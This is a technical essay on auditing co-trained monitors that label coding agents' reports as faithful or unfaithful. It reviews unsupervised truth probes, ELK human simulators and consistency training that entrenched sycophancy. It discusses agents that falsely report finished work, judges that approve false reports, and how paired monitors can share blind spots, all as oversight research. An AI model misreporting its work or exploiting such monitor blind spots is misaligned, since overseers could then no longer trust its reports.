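The largest language models in the *Co-RL* and *Co-rewarding* experiments have 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems. Nearly all the tasks have answers that a program can check, so the researchers could see whether training had worked. The best *Co-RL* results come from separate models of different families, while this proposal uses two views of a single model.

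In *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026), pairs of different models exchange their sampled answers during training, but the models are again small and the tests are in mathematics.

The *Co-RL* experiment closest to using two views of one model paired two copies that started with the same weights. Training them separately was enough to do better than self-rewarding on average. To separate a probe from a written verdict in the same way, an overseer should keep the underlying model fixed and train a small set of additional weights for each view. Otherwise, every update that trains the verdict also changes the activations that the probe reads, and the views may drift towards the same mistakes. The T0 experiments kept the large model fixed in this way, although their second view came from another model.

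Other researchers divide one model into two roles. In *CoVerRL* (2026), the model answers each question several times, and the majority answer becomes a draft label. The same model then acts as a verifier, judging solutions that led to that answer, and training improves it in both roles. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) derives two sets of signals from one model in a two-stage vote and combines them. This method did better than majority voting on eight benchmarks and trained more stably. Neither method gives the two roles separate weights, so a false belief in the model can affect both.

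GeoMin, the activation filter that did best in the loan test, comes closest to pairing an internal view with a behavioural one. It uses labelled questions to learn what the model's activations look like when its answers are right and when they are wrong. On an unlabelled question, the majority answer is the pseudo-label. GeoMin rates that label as more reliable if the activations behind the majority answers resemble those of right answers and the activations behind the other answers resemble those of wrong ones.

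Qwen3-8B averaged 47.9% on six mathematics benchmarks after training using GeoMin with true labels for 10% of the training questions. Training with true labels for all the questions gave 46.7%, and the best method without any labels gave 42.7%. Yang, Zhu and colleagues ran this comparison on mathematics, where right and wrong answers are easy to label. GeoMin is also only half of a co-training loop, because it uses activations to filter the labels produced by voting but never uses those labels to retrain the filter.

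## Testing whether the views agree on the truth or on something else

Co-training pushes two views towards agreement, and they can agree on any feature of the reports that both can detect. Suppose both learn to predict whether a typical reviewer would believe a report. If reviewers would believe 3,000 of the 7,400 unfaithful reports and reject 600 of the 12,600 truthful ones, the views could agree on all 20,000 reports with full confidence and still be wrong about 3,600. An overseer most needs help with the 3,000 unfaithful reports labelled as truthful, because people miss them too.

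### Why agreement can't pick out the truth

Under conditional independence, the two views have only the label in common, so unlabelled data leaves only four possible labellings. Real views share more than the label. If both also show whether a report is about a website, the reports fall into four groups, truthful and unfaithful, each with and without a website. Each group can take either label without making the views disagree, so 2⁴ = 16 labellings give perfect agreement. With k shared yes/no features, including truthfulness, there can be up to 2ᵏ groups and 2^(2ᵏ) such labellings, which is 256 for three features. Only one of these labellings is the truth, and in another, every report about a website is labelled unfaithful.

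The labels that training settles on depend on the seed labels and on which features are salient (strongly represented by the model). Most of the evidence about this comes from unsupervised elicitation methods, which try to get a model to state what it represents as true without using ground-truth labels. Like co-training, these methods look for labels that are consistent in some specified way.

### Contrast-consistent search

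Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). It looks for truth in a model's activations using little more than the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. (Collin Burns also led the later weak-to-strong experiments.) Applied to the reports, it would work like this:

1. Ask whether a report is truthful, and make two copies of the question, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No".
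2. Run the model on both copies and record its activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" copy, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train one probe that turns each copy's activations into a probability that the copy is true. Call these p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

The probe minimises the average over all questions of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

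The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for every question, which would give a loss of 0.25 per question. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and probabilities of 1 and 0 give a loss of zero. The two copies act much like two views that have to agree, except that the same probe is applied to both. The loss does not determine which of the two groups is the true one, so Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the more accurate one.

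Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for favouring one answer, and a probe trained on true labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before each real one, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. But models behaved similarly when the added questions had correct answers, so the extra text may have confused UnifiedQA without misleading it. The result also depended on which activations CCS used. With those from the decoder, the part of the model that writes the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as UnifiedQA's own answers. An overseer who wants an internal view to differ from the written verdict should therefore avoid taking it from activations close to the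 output.

Burns and colleagues nearly matched CCS without its loss by using the direction in which the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations varied most (the top principal component), which reached 70.1% accuracy. They concluded that truth is often a salient feature of a model. The result could also mean that CCS finds whatever feature is most salient, which on their datasets happened to be the right answer.

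### Any feature can be consistent

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss can't distinguish truth from any other yes/no feature. Let h be 1 if a report mentions a database and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

[h − h]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

It is therefore a perfect solution, and it detects databases. A second theorem shows that any probe can be converted into one that gives any chosen set of answers without changing a symmetrical version of the loss.

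The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues added misleading features to standard datasets. They first ended each prompt about a film review with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Label-free methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, identified which word had been added with 100% accuracy.

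Next they inserted a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a third test, Alice gave no opinion on the text, and the examples in the prompt showed only that she answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for texts about companies while staying accurate on other topics. The other label-free methods were mostly accurate on this test.

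These probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in the second test a probe could instead have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. The right answer was still present in the activations, since a probe trained on true labels worked well in all their experiments, so trusted labels can find it here when consistency can't.

Comparing two label-free methods would have been a poor check because CCS and the principal-component method agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would, even though only CCS uses consistency.

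Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency requirements to exclude features like the random word, but not features that represent another person's beliefs, because those beliefs are also largely consistent. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and choose the right one. Farquhar and colleagues think there are many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. These features could easily include one for what a typical code reviewer would believe.

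### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. It maximises

score = α × (sum of log P(label | example, all other labelled examples)) − (number of contradictions)

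Here P is the probability that the model assigns to a label when given the rest of the labelled set, and α sets the weight of this term. Simple rules define the contradictions. For instance, two different answers to one problem can't both be correct. Without these rules, the search can settle on giving every example the same label, because identical labels are easy to predict. This almost always happened on a dataset of preferences between chatbot responses.

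The search can't try every possible labelling, so it builds one up:

1. Label eight examples at random.
2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates, changing older labels if that gives a better score.
4. Keep the result if the score has improved. If it has fallen, keep the result only with probability exp(change in score / T), where the "temperature" T drops from 10 to 0.01 during the search.
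5. Return to step 2.

The high temperature at the start lets the search escape a bad starting point. The search took two to four steps per example on average.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels. The table compares these models' accuracy with that of CCS and of models trained on external labels.

| | School mathematics | Common misconceptions | More helpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
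| CCS | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |
| True labels | 78.1% | 92.0% | – |
| Crowd workers' labels | – | – | 65.5% |

ICM also did well on a task people find hard, deciding which of two blog posts a man had written. Its accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 80.5% with true labels and about 60% for human annotators. Wen and colleagues then trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a scaled-up version of ICM in place of human preference labels. On average, this assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

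They also built a task that ICM should fail. The model had to judge which of two poems was better, where the better poem was defined as the one that mentioned the sun. The model was not given this rule, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun, so searching for coherent labels would not find the rule. An overseer's definition of an unfaithful report could be similarly hard to find. Yang and colleagues' definition includes claims that merely go beyond the records, and a model's concept of a false report may be narrower.

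ICM could also select the wrong feature. Suppose 1,000 reports are labelled by truthfulness, and the model assigns each label a probability of 0.9 given the others. The natural logarithms of these probabilities sum to about −105. If the reports are instead labelled by whether a reviewer would believe them, and the model assigns each label a probability of 0.99, the sum is about −10. ICM would select the second labelling because its sum is higher.

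Trusted labels might not prevent this if the overseer used them only to start the search. When Wen and colleagues started the search with labels that were all wrong, accuracy fell only moderately, because later steps corrected them. Those steps could also overwrite correct labels if the most coherent labelling wasn't the true one. To be safe, the overseer should keep trusted labels fixed throughout training.

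### Three harder conditions

Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability overcomes the problem with CCS. Canavan and colleagues suspected that such results depend on convenient datasets, where truth is the most salient feature, the classes are balanced and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties.

They compared label-free probes (including CCS and principal components) and prompts against "easy-to-hard" probes. They trained the easy-to-hard probes on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied them to the harder task. In place of ICM, they used bootstrapped prompting, which takes less compute. In this method, a model labels examples over several rounds, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. Earlier work had found that ICM and bootstrapped prompting produce labels of similar accuracy. All the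 tests used Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, which answered without written reasoning.

**Salient features other than truth.** The first task was to identify which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. When the researchers added a sentence in which a professor gave the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they instead added exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and when they changed its tense, most stayed within 2. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on how strongly the model represents the cue.

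They then used naturally occurring features. LIAR is a collection of political statements labeled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's predictions matched leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked about accuracy, the predictions still matched leaning better for every method except ensembles built from principal components. When the prompt asked whether comments from a news site were sexually explicit, the predictions matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better, for every method except bootstrapped prompting.

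This result is worrying for co-training because the prompt clearly stated that the task was to judge truthfulness. Two views given the same prompt could still both predict something else.

**Imbalanced data.** An overseer looking for rare sabotage will have mostly harmless examples. To imitate this, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten commands from a coding agent, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. When the training set was 99% or 100% safe, only the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC above 0.75, with 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. The imbalance couldn't affect this probe because it doesn't use the unlabelled training set.

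On mathematics, CCS and the principal-component probe got clearly worse when every solution in the training set was correct, but did as well as usual or better when every solution was wrong. The second result surprised the researchers, because subtracting the averages should have removed information about truth in both cases.

**Questions without an answer.** The last dataset mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false. A good method would score correct solutions high, wrong ones low and opinions in between. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. This share would be 50% for a method that treated both kinds of statement alike, and close to 100% for an ideal one. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC above 0.8, but none reached a share of 60%, which means their scores were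 about as spread out for the opinions as for the mathematics.

Agents' reports contain such statements too, for example "The code is now much cleaner." In co-training, this kind of overconfidence would put arbitrary labels into the training data.

The researchers also tested possible remedies. One, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), groups similar contrast pairs and subtracts each group's averages, so that a feature like Alice's opinion should cancel out. It hardly improved accuracy with the professor's cue. Another combined CCS with the easy-to-hard probe.

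The third was an ensemble of 128 or 256 probes, some built from random directions and some from principal components. In the consensus-weighted version, each new probe labels the training set and gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half the examples, and −1 otherwise. A second version gives more weight to probes that do well on the easy task. Ensembles were more robust to some of the added features, and those built from principal components were the exception on LIAR, but no version worked reliably across the tests. Consensus has a weakness here because if most of the probes respond to the professor, the vote will too.

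None of these experiments used co-training, and Canavan and colleagues left out methods that fine-tune the model on its labels. Co-training also uses some trusted labels, which the label-free methods lacked. But the professor's cue made both probes and prompts fail, and these are the two kinds of view an overseer would most naturally take from a single model.

### A planted-cue test

An overseer can turn these experiments into a test for any pair of views:

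1. Take trusted reports that neither view has trained on.
2. Choose a cue that is unrelated to truth but that a model might treat as evidence. The professor sentence adapts easily: "I'm not sure, but a senior engineer said this report is accurate."
3. Make two copies of each report that differ only in the cue. In one the engineer calls the report accurate, and in the other inaccurate.
4. Have both views label every copy, and count the reports on which each view's label follows the cue.
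5. Repeat the test with a pair of sentences that should make no difference, such as two different names for the engineer. This shows how often the labels change for no good reason.

Suppose that, out of 200 reports, view A follows the cue on 30, view B on 24, and both on the same 20. If they did so independently, they would both follow it on fewer than 4. On each of the 20 reports, both views give the same wrong label to one of the two copies, so an agreement filter would accept that label. If every one of the 20,000 reports contained such a cue, pointing in a random direction, about 1,000 of the agreed labels would be wrong because of it.

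The cue must appear in input that both views receive. If a probe and a written verdict both use the whole session, any cue in the session reaches both. If one view uses only the report's wording and the other uses the log, the request and a list of claims, a remark in the request reaches only the second view and can't cause a shared error by itself. A cue for that pair belongs in the claims, for example "A senior engineer approved this change", because the claims come from the report and both views receive them.

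This version tests the views after training. Farquhar and colleagues and Canavan and colleagues also put their cues in the training data, which is a harder test because the method can then learn the cue instead of the truth. An overseer could do the same in a trial run on, say, 2,000 reports, with the cue assigned at random in both the trusted and the unlabelled ones. If the views' predictions match the cue even though the trusted labels contradict it half the time, those labels have too little influence. The overseer could also train a probe on only the trusted labels for comparison. If the cue doesn't affect the probe's predictions but does affect those of the co-trained views, the model represents the truth and co-training has moved the views away from it.

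A planted cue is artificial, so the overseer should also test features that the reports already have. The most important is believability, which someone can judge by reading each trusted report quickly, without the log, and saying whether it seems truthful. With the numbers at the start of this section, that quick judgement would differ from the careful label on about 36 of 200 reports. If both views match the quick judgement on 30 of those 36, they are predicting what people believe. Two views that were each wrong 10% of the time, independently, would both match it on fewer than one of the 36 on average. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because views that predict belief would still be right on about 85% of the 200 reports.

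Failing either test is strong evidence against a pair of views. Passing is weaker evidence in their favor, because the overseer can test only for features that somebody has thought of. The test also has to use a cue that a method is likely to follow instead of the truth. For example, most of the methods that followed the professor would have passed a test based on tense.

### When both views are consistently wrong

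The believability test works only on reports where a careful check can correct a quick impression. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses outputs on which even the most careful human check may be wrong. The center had offered prizes for ways of "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), which means making a model report what it knows.

Its standard example is an AI that predicts what a camera guarding a diamond will show. The camera shows the same pictures whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. After the theft, a "direct translator", which reports what happened according to the AI's internal state, answers that the diamond is gone. A "human simulator", which reports what a person looking at the pictures would think, answers that it is safe. The two give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened, so trusted labels from those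 cases fit both equally well.

Some entrants proposed training several reporters and keeping those that agree. The Alignment Research Center replied that this helps only if at least one is a direct translator, and training one is the hard part. If training tends to produce human simulators, they will agree with each other, and selecting for agreement will favour them. A related proposal was to show each reporter a random part of the AI's activations, which resembles splitting one layer into two views. This fails if human simulation needs fewer activations than direct translation, because any part large enough for direct translation would then also be large enough for human simulation.

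These counterexamples rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They show that a method could fail, but not how often it would. They still apply to co-training, which has no step that favours a direct translator over a human simulator when both fit the trusted labels.

Co-training could also go wrong if the judge deliberately approves false reports. An internal view might help, because a model that lies may still represent the truth in its activations. Burns and colleagues hoped CCS could eventually detect such lies, but had no lying models to test it on. Co-training could remove this advantage, because a probe trained on the judge's false verdicts would learn to agree with them.

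UK AISI lists as an open question whether consistency training can remove misalignment that a model already has. Two of its researchers, Africa and Mani (2026), have since partly answered this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways and then applied seven consistency methods, five of which generate labels for the model to train on. One of these five, multi-view consistency, is fairly close to an agreement filter because it keeps an answer only if the model gives the same one in at least one other format, such as after written reasoning. Another method, activation consistency training, makes a model's activations on a prompt with a misleading cue match its activations on the same prompt without the cue.

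| Misbehaviour | Runs in which label-generating methods reduced it | Average change from activation consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | 63% | −55.2 points |
| Broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice | 72% | −17.2 points |
| Relying on a misleading feature of restaurant reviews | 50% | +9.5 points |
| Sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong answer) | 25% | +18.8 points |

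Consistency training usually made sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani suggest that it suppresses behaviour that varies between contexts and strengthens behaviour that stays the same. Their sycophantic models gave nearly uniform praise and agreement, while the reward-hacking models tried many different tricks. Plain self-training, with no selection for consistency, left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7 points), so the selection probably caused the increase. The increase occurred mainly in Llama models without instruction training (19.8 points on average, versus −0.2 for the instruction-trained versions). Africa and Mani didn't test a model that schemes against its overseers, but they expect scheming to be coherent, like sycophancy.

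Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They found that consistency training reduced misalignment in four further settings, including attacks that insert text as if the model had written it and misbehaviour that appears only under certain conditions. Training against one problem sometimes also reduced another.

The difference probably comes from how the models behaved without the misleading context. Africa and Mani note that earlier studies started with models that answered honestly without such prompting, so consistency spread the honest behaviour. Their own sycophantic models often misbehaved on the clean prompts too. An overseer can check for this problem before training by giving each view trusted reports with no cue in them. If a view is already wrong on a whole kind of report, making it more consistent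 will probably strengthen the error.

### Why truth might still win

The case for optimism is that lies become harder to keep consistent as the number of questions grows. UK AISI describes a version of this hypothesis for debates between AI systems, in which each additional consistency rule should exclude false arguments faster than true ones. If each cross-check independently had a 10% chance of exposing an improvised lie, about 12% of such lies would survive 20 checks. Cross-checking wouldn't work against a human simulator, because its answers all come from one coherent picture of the world.

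In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) provide some theory and a small experiment in support. They define coherence as the joint probability that a model assigns to a whole set of answers, each conditioned on the ones before it. They prove a lower bound on accuracy that is highest when this model is the best available approximation to the process that generates the correct answers. In practice, they use a pretrained language model. They acknowledge that the bound is for the worst case and may be loose.

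In the experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related mathematics problems, and also solutions that were meant to be wrong but convincing. The judge was a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, far too weak to follow the mathematics. When it scored each solution separately, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. Qiu and colleagues then measured how much more probable the solutions became when the judge read them together:

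coherence gain = log P(all solutions together) − sum of log P(each solution alone)

The honest solutions scored higher by this measure. The deception came from a prompt, though, and the experiment didn't test a model trained to keep its lies consistent. In a separate experiment, a search that maximised coherence sometimes collapsed onto coherent but inaccurate answers until the researchers tied it to its starting point.

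This gives an overseer a reason to compare reports with each other, as well as comparing two views of each report. If an agent falsely reports that it has finished a database migration, the log of a later session may show another agent running that migration. A reviewer at the time would have believed the first report, so a view that predicts reviewers' beliefs would approve it, and the later log would show that the view was wrong. UK AISI notes that nobody knows whether consistency over any fixed number of questions guarantees consistency overall. Even without that guarantee, a contradiction between sessions can expose an error on which both views agreed.

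## Auditing the pseudo-labels and deciding when to stop

Planted cues and comparisons between sessions can expose kinds of error that somebody has thought of. To learn how many pseudo-labels are wrong, the overseer has to pay experts to check some of them. The experts can start with reports on which the views disagree, but the budget must also cover reports on which they agree, because that is where the views' shared errors are.

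### Checking the disagreements

When two views give a report different labels, at least one label is wrong, so an expert's answer always corrects a mistake. Muslea, Minton and Knoblock based co-testing on this observation in *Selective Sampling With Redundant Views*. The method trains a classifier on each view, has an expert label one of the unlabelled examples on which the two classifiers differ, and repeats.

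The simplest version picks a disagreement at random. The conservative version picks one where the classifiers are about equally confident. The aggressive version picks one where both are very confident, which works well on clean data but mostly finds noise on messy data.

*Active Learning with Multiple Views* (2011), by the same researchers, compares co-testing with co-training on Blum and Mitchell's course pages. Co-training reached about 95% accuracy with 12 labelled pages and did no better with 180. Co-testing was below 95% with fewer than 40 labels but eventually reached 98%. Co-training is therefore better when labels are very scarce, but co-testing is better when an expert can supply more.

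Expert labels and co-training also combine well. Muslea, Minton and Knoblock (2002) alternated expert labels with a form of co-training on text-classification tasks in which they controlled how correlated the views were. The combination did better than the other algorithms they tested, and they suggest that the expert labels compensated for the correlation. *On Multi-View Active Learning and the Combination with Semi-Supervised Learning* adds theoretical support, reporting that if the data is expanding, the number of labels needed grows with log(1/e) instead of 1/e, where e is the target error. Lowering the target from 10% to 0.1% would then take about three times as many labels instead of a hundred times as many, ignoring constants.

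Co-testing wastes labels when one view is much worse than the other. On 33 tasks of extracting items such as prices from web pages, its aggressive version learned a perfect rule for 30, compared with 7 for random sampling. On the other three, most disagreements came from a bad view, from which the rule couldn't be learned with any number of labels. A classifier that reads only the report's wording could cause the same problem, which is another reason to let it abstain on most reports.

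Shared errors are a more serious limit. Suppose again that each view is wrong on 10% of the 20,000 reports and that their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Even if experts labeled all 1,800 disagreements, 1,100 of the labels the views agree on would still be wrong. The disagreements would expose only 45% of either view's errors, a share that Gorbett and colleagues call coverage. Training the classifiers on the expert labels may happen to correct a shared error, but the overseer can't tell from the disagreements that the error exists.

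### Checking a random sample of the agreements

If a share p of the agreed labels is wrong, n random checks find no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 checks without an error, the overseer can be 95% confident that no more than 1% of the 18,200 agreed labels, or 182, are wrong. After 30 checks without an error, the limit is 10%.

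The limit rises quickly once errors turn up:

| Errors found | Upper limit after 300 checks | Checks needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 475 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 775 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1,050 |

The overseer should use an exact method for these limits. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), on medical trials with few or no adverse events, warns that the common approximate formulas can't be applied when the count is zero.

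Requiring zero errors in a sample of 300 also rejects many good sets of labels. If 0.5% of the labels were wrong, half the permitted rate, a sample of 300 would contain no errors only 22% of the time.

Auditing after every round and stopping at the first pass makes it more likely that bad labels pass by luck. Suppose the true error rate stays exactly at the limit, so that each audit has a 5% chance of passing. Over ten rounds, the chance that at least one audit passes is about 40%. To avoid this, the overseer can audit only once, after training ends, or run each of the ten audits at 99.5% confidence, which raises the number of clean checks needed per audit from 300 to about 530.

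Some shared errors can be found without experts. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, so exactly one is true. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In their worst case, 37% of the jointly accepted claims were false, and counting these contradictions proved that at least 11% were false. For the coding-agent reports, the overseer could get such pairs by also asking each view the negated question. The count misses errors that both views make consistently. With the models' tendency to say yes removed, the count caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in written outputs and 5% to 77% of those made by probes.

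They also trained a detector to rank jointly accepted claims by how likely they were to be false. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar kinds of data but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones. An overseer could use such a ranking to find errors to fix, but would still have to estimate the error rate from a random sample, because the top of the ranking contains more errors than the rest.

### Rare categories with serious consequences

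A low overall error rate can hide a category in which many labels are wrong. Suppose that in 200 of the 18,200 agreed reports the agent deleted data, and that both views wrongly approve 100 of these. Those errors add only 0.55 percentage points to the overall error rate. A random sample of 300 reports would include about three in which the agent deleted data, and would have a 19% chance of containing none of the 100 errors. Even if an expert checked every report, the overall error rate could still be below 1%, so reporting that figure alone would not reveal the problem.

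The remedy is to divide the reports into categories and sample each one separately. Ten checks within the deletion category would almost certainly find an error if half the labels were wrong, and 60 checks with no errors would suggest that the category's error rate is at most about 5%. To get an overall rate, the overseer multiplies each category's error rate by the category's share of the reports and adds the results.

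The categories have to depend on something the overseer can see without knowing the right label, such as which commands appear in the log. They should reflect how much harm a wrong label could do as well as how common the reports are. Label-free methods are also least reliable on rare cases, as Canavan and colleagues found with malicious commands.

### When the experts make the same mistake

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking of any study that found no harm how thorough its detection methods were, and how many patients it followed for how long. The 3/n rule accounts only for the number of cases checked. If experts notice a share s of the errors they are shown, and find none in n checks, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/(n·s). Experts who catch half the errors would therefore need 600 checks without finding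 an error to support a 1% limit. If they believe that any successful push delivers the work, they will miss every push to the wrong repository, so s is zero for those errors and no number of checks can limit their estimated rate.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect such gaps. They argue that training an AI on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the rest. They also expect some "alien mistakes", which reviewers may miss because people rarely make them.

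Another language model is a poor substitute for an expert, because it may share the views' errors too. Kim and colleagues recommend checking the accuracy of each combination of judge and judged model against true answers. Three other substitutes depend less on anyone's judgement:

- **Outcomes known later.** A developer may reopen a task, revert a change or complain that a branch never arrived. The overseer can hold back some reports for a month and then compare the labels with what happened. The absence of a complaint is weak evidence, since nobody may have noticed the fault.
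- **Executable tests.** A program can run the test suite on a clean copy of the code, or check that the branch in the user's pull request contains the agent's changes. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses verification during training as well, to weight the votes that determine a pseudo-label. Such tests work only for claims precise enough for a program to check.
- **Planted faults.** The overseer takes a session with a truthful report, undoes part of the work and adjusts the log to match, but leaves the report unchanged. The right label is then known without an expert's opinion. Mixed in among ordinary reports, these cases measure how many faults the experts catch. They also show directly whether both views accept a given kind of fault.

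Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests for AI research. One uses completed research projects whose results the AI can't have seen. In another, a red team hides errors in a collection of papers and a second team tries to find them. Later outcomes complement planted errors because they can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

### Why two agreeing views are not two confirmations

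Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI are mainly concerned with a larger version of this problem. They consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. People or agents then combine the findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new AI isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate can be badly wrong even if no agent sabotages the work and every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

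In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each with some evidence that the next AI is safe. Treating the papers as independent makes the risk look very low, but the risk is much higher if all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how AI systems behave.

Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. If the odds that the AI is unsafe start out even and each paper halves them, ten independent papers would reduce the probability to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 5%. Almost all of that comes from the possibility that the theory is false, so further papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

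They trace such correlations to three sources: agents share weights, training data and training methods; human reviewers share biases; and research projects share assumptions and techniques. A group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are correlated, and the pattern of dependence can change suddenly when a new AI gains an ability that many papers had assumed it lacked. They suggest mapping the dependencies explicitly, as some safety engineers do, and relying on fewer pieces of evidence where possible. The paper argues that these problems could occur but doesn't measure how correlated AI-written research is.

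The same reasoning applies to a pair of views. Suppose that 37% of reports are unfaithful and that each view is wrong on 10% of the reports in each class. If one view labels a report truthful, the probability that it is unfaithful falls to about 6%. If the second view agrees, the probability falls to 0.7% when the two views' errors are independent within each class, but only to 3.6% when those errors have a correlation of 0.5. If both views always label a certain kind of report truthful, the second view's agreement provides no evidence about those reports.

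An audit by the experts who labelled the seed reports doesn't independently confirm the pseudo-labels. A program's check of the branch or a user's later complaint is better evidence than the judgment of a second expert with the same training.

### Warning signs during a run

Three measurements cost little to record after each round. None has only one explanation:

| Sign | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation |
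|---|---|---|
| Agreement rises but accuracy on trusted labels doesn't | The gain is too small to see in the sample | The views are learning each other's mistakes |
| The share of reports labelled unfaithful drifts | Later rounds select different kinds of reports | One class is disappearing or leaking into the other |
| One view stops correcting the other | It has nothing left to teach | The two views have become nearly identical |

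With 200 trusted labels and 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the overseer can see small changes better by following individual reports. Knowing that a round turned eight trusted reports from right to wrong and two from wrong to right is more informative than knowing that accuracy fell three points. The share of unfaithful labels can drift just because each round selects different reports, so the overseer can relabel one fixed set each round to remove that effect. When there are no corrections, experts can label some of the remaining disagreements to find out why. If one view is still right on many of them, the exchange has stopped too early, perhaps because the confidence threshold is too strict.

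A shared error that was present from the start may change none of these measurements. For example, both views call the 1,000 unfaithful reports in the blind spot truthful. Because the views agree on these reports in every round, the reports don't contribute to a rise in agreement, and neither view corrects the other. They lower the share of reports labelled unfaithful from 37% to 32%, which is still within the 31% to 44% range consistent with 200 trusted labels. However, both views will be wrong about roughly one trusted report in 20 in every round, and experts should read those reports for something they have in common.

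A confident majority vote doesn't show that a pseudo-label is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes two causes of a wrong majority, a sample of answers that is too small and a model that favours the wrong answer. More votes fix only the first. If a model has a 30% chance of being right on a yes/no question, the paper's bound implies that a majority of 101 votes will be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. The paper concludes that nobody can generally identify this kind of bias without outside supervision, because a wrong answer the model gives consistently looks reliable.

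### A worked audit with 500 labels

Suppose the overseer has measured how far the views' errors coincide, run the planted-cue test, and found no reason to reject the pair. There is money for 500 more expert labels. Before training begins, the overseer writes down three rules:

1. Training ends after five rounds, or earlier if two rounds in a row turn more held-out trusted reports from right to wrong than from wrong to right.
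2. The overseer accepts the agreed labels in a category only if the 95% upper limit on their error rate is below 5%.
3. The overseer abandons all the pseudo-labels if the largest category fails, or if the experts miss more than half the planted faults.

Training runs for five rounds. The views now agree on 19,600 reports and disagree on 400. The overseer divides the agreed reports by what the log shows, and spends 420 of the labels as follows, keeping 80 in reserve:

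| Where the labels go | Reports | Labels | Wrong | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed, agent deleted data or changed permissions | 400 | 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| Agreed, agent pushed, published or deployed work | 3,200 | 100 | 25 | 33% |
| Agreed, everything else | 16,000 | 140 | 0 | 2.1% |
| Disagreements | 400 | 80 | – | – |
| Planted faults | 40 | 40 | – | – |

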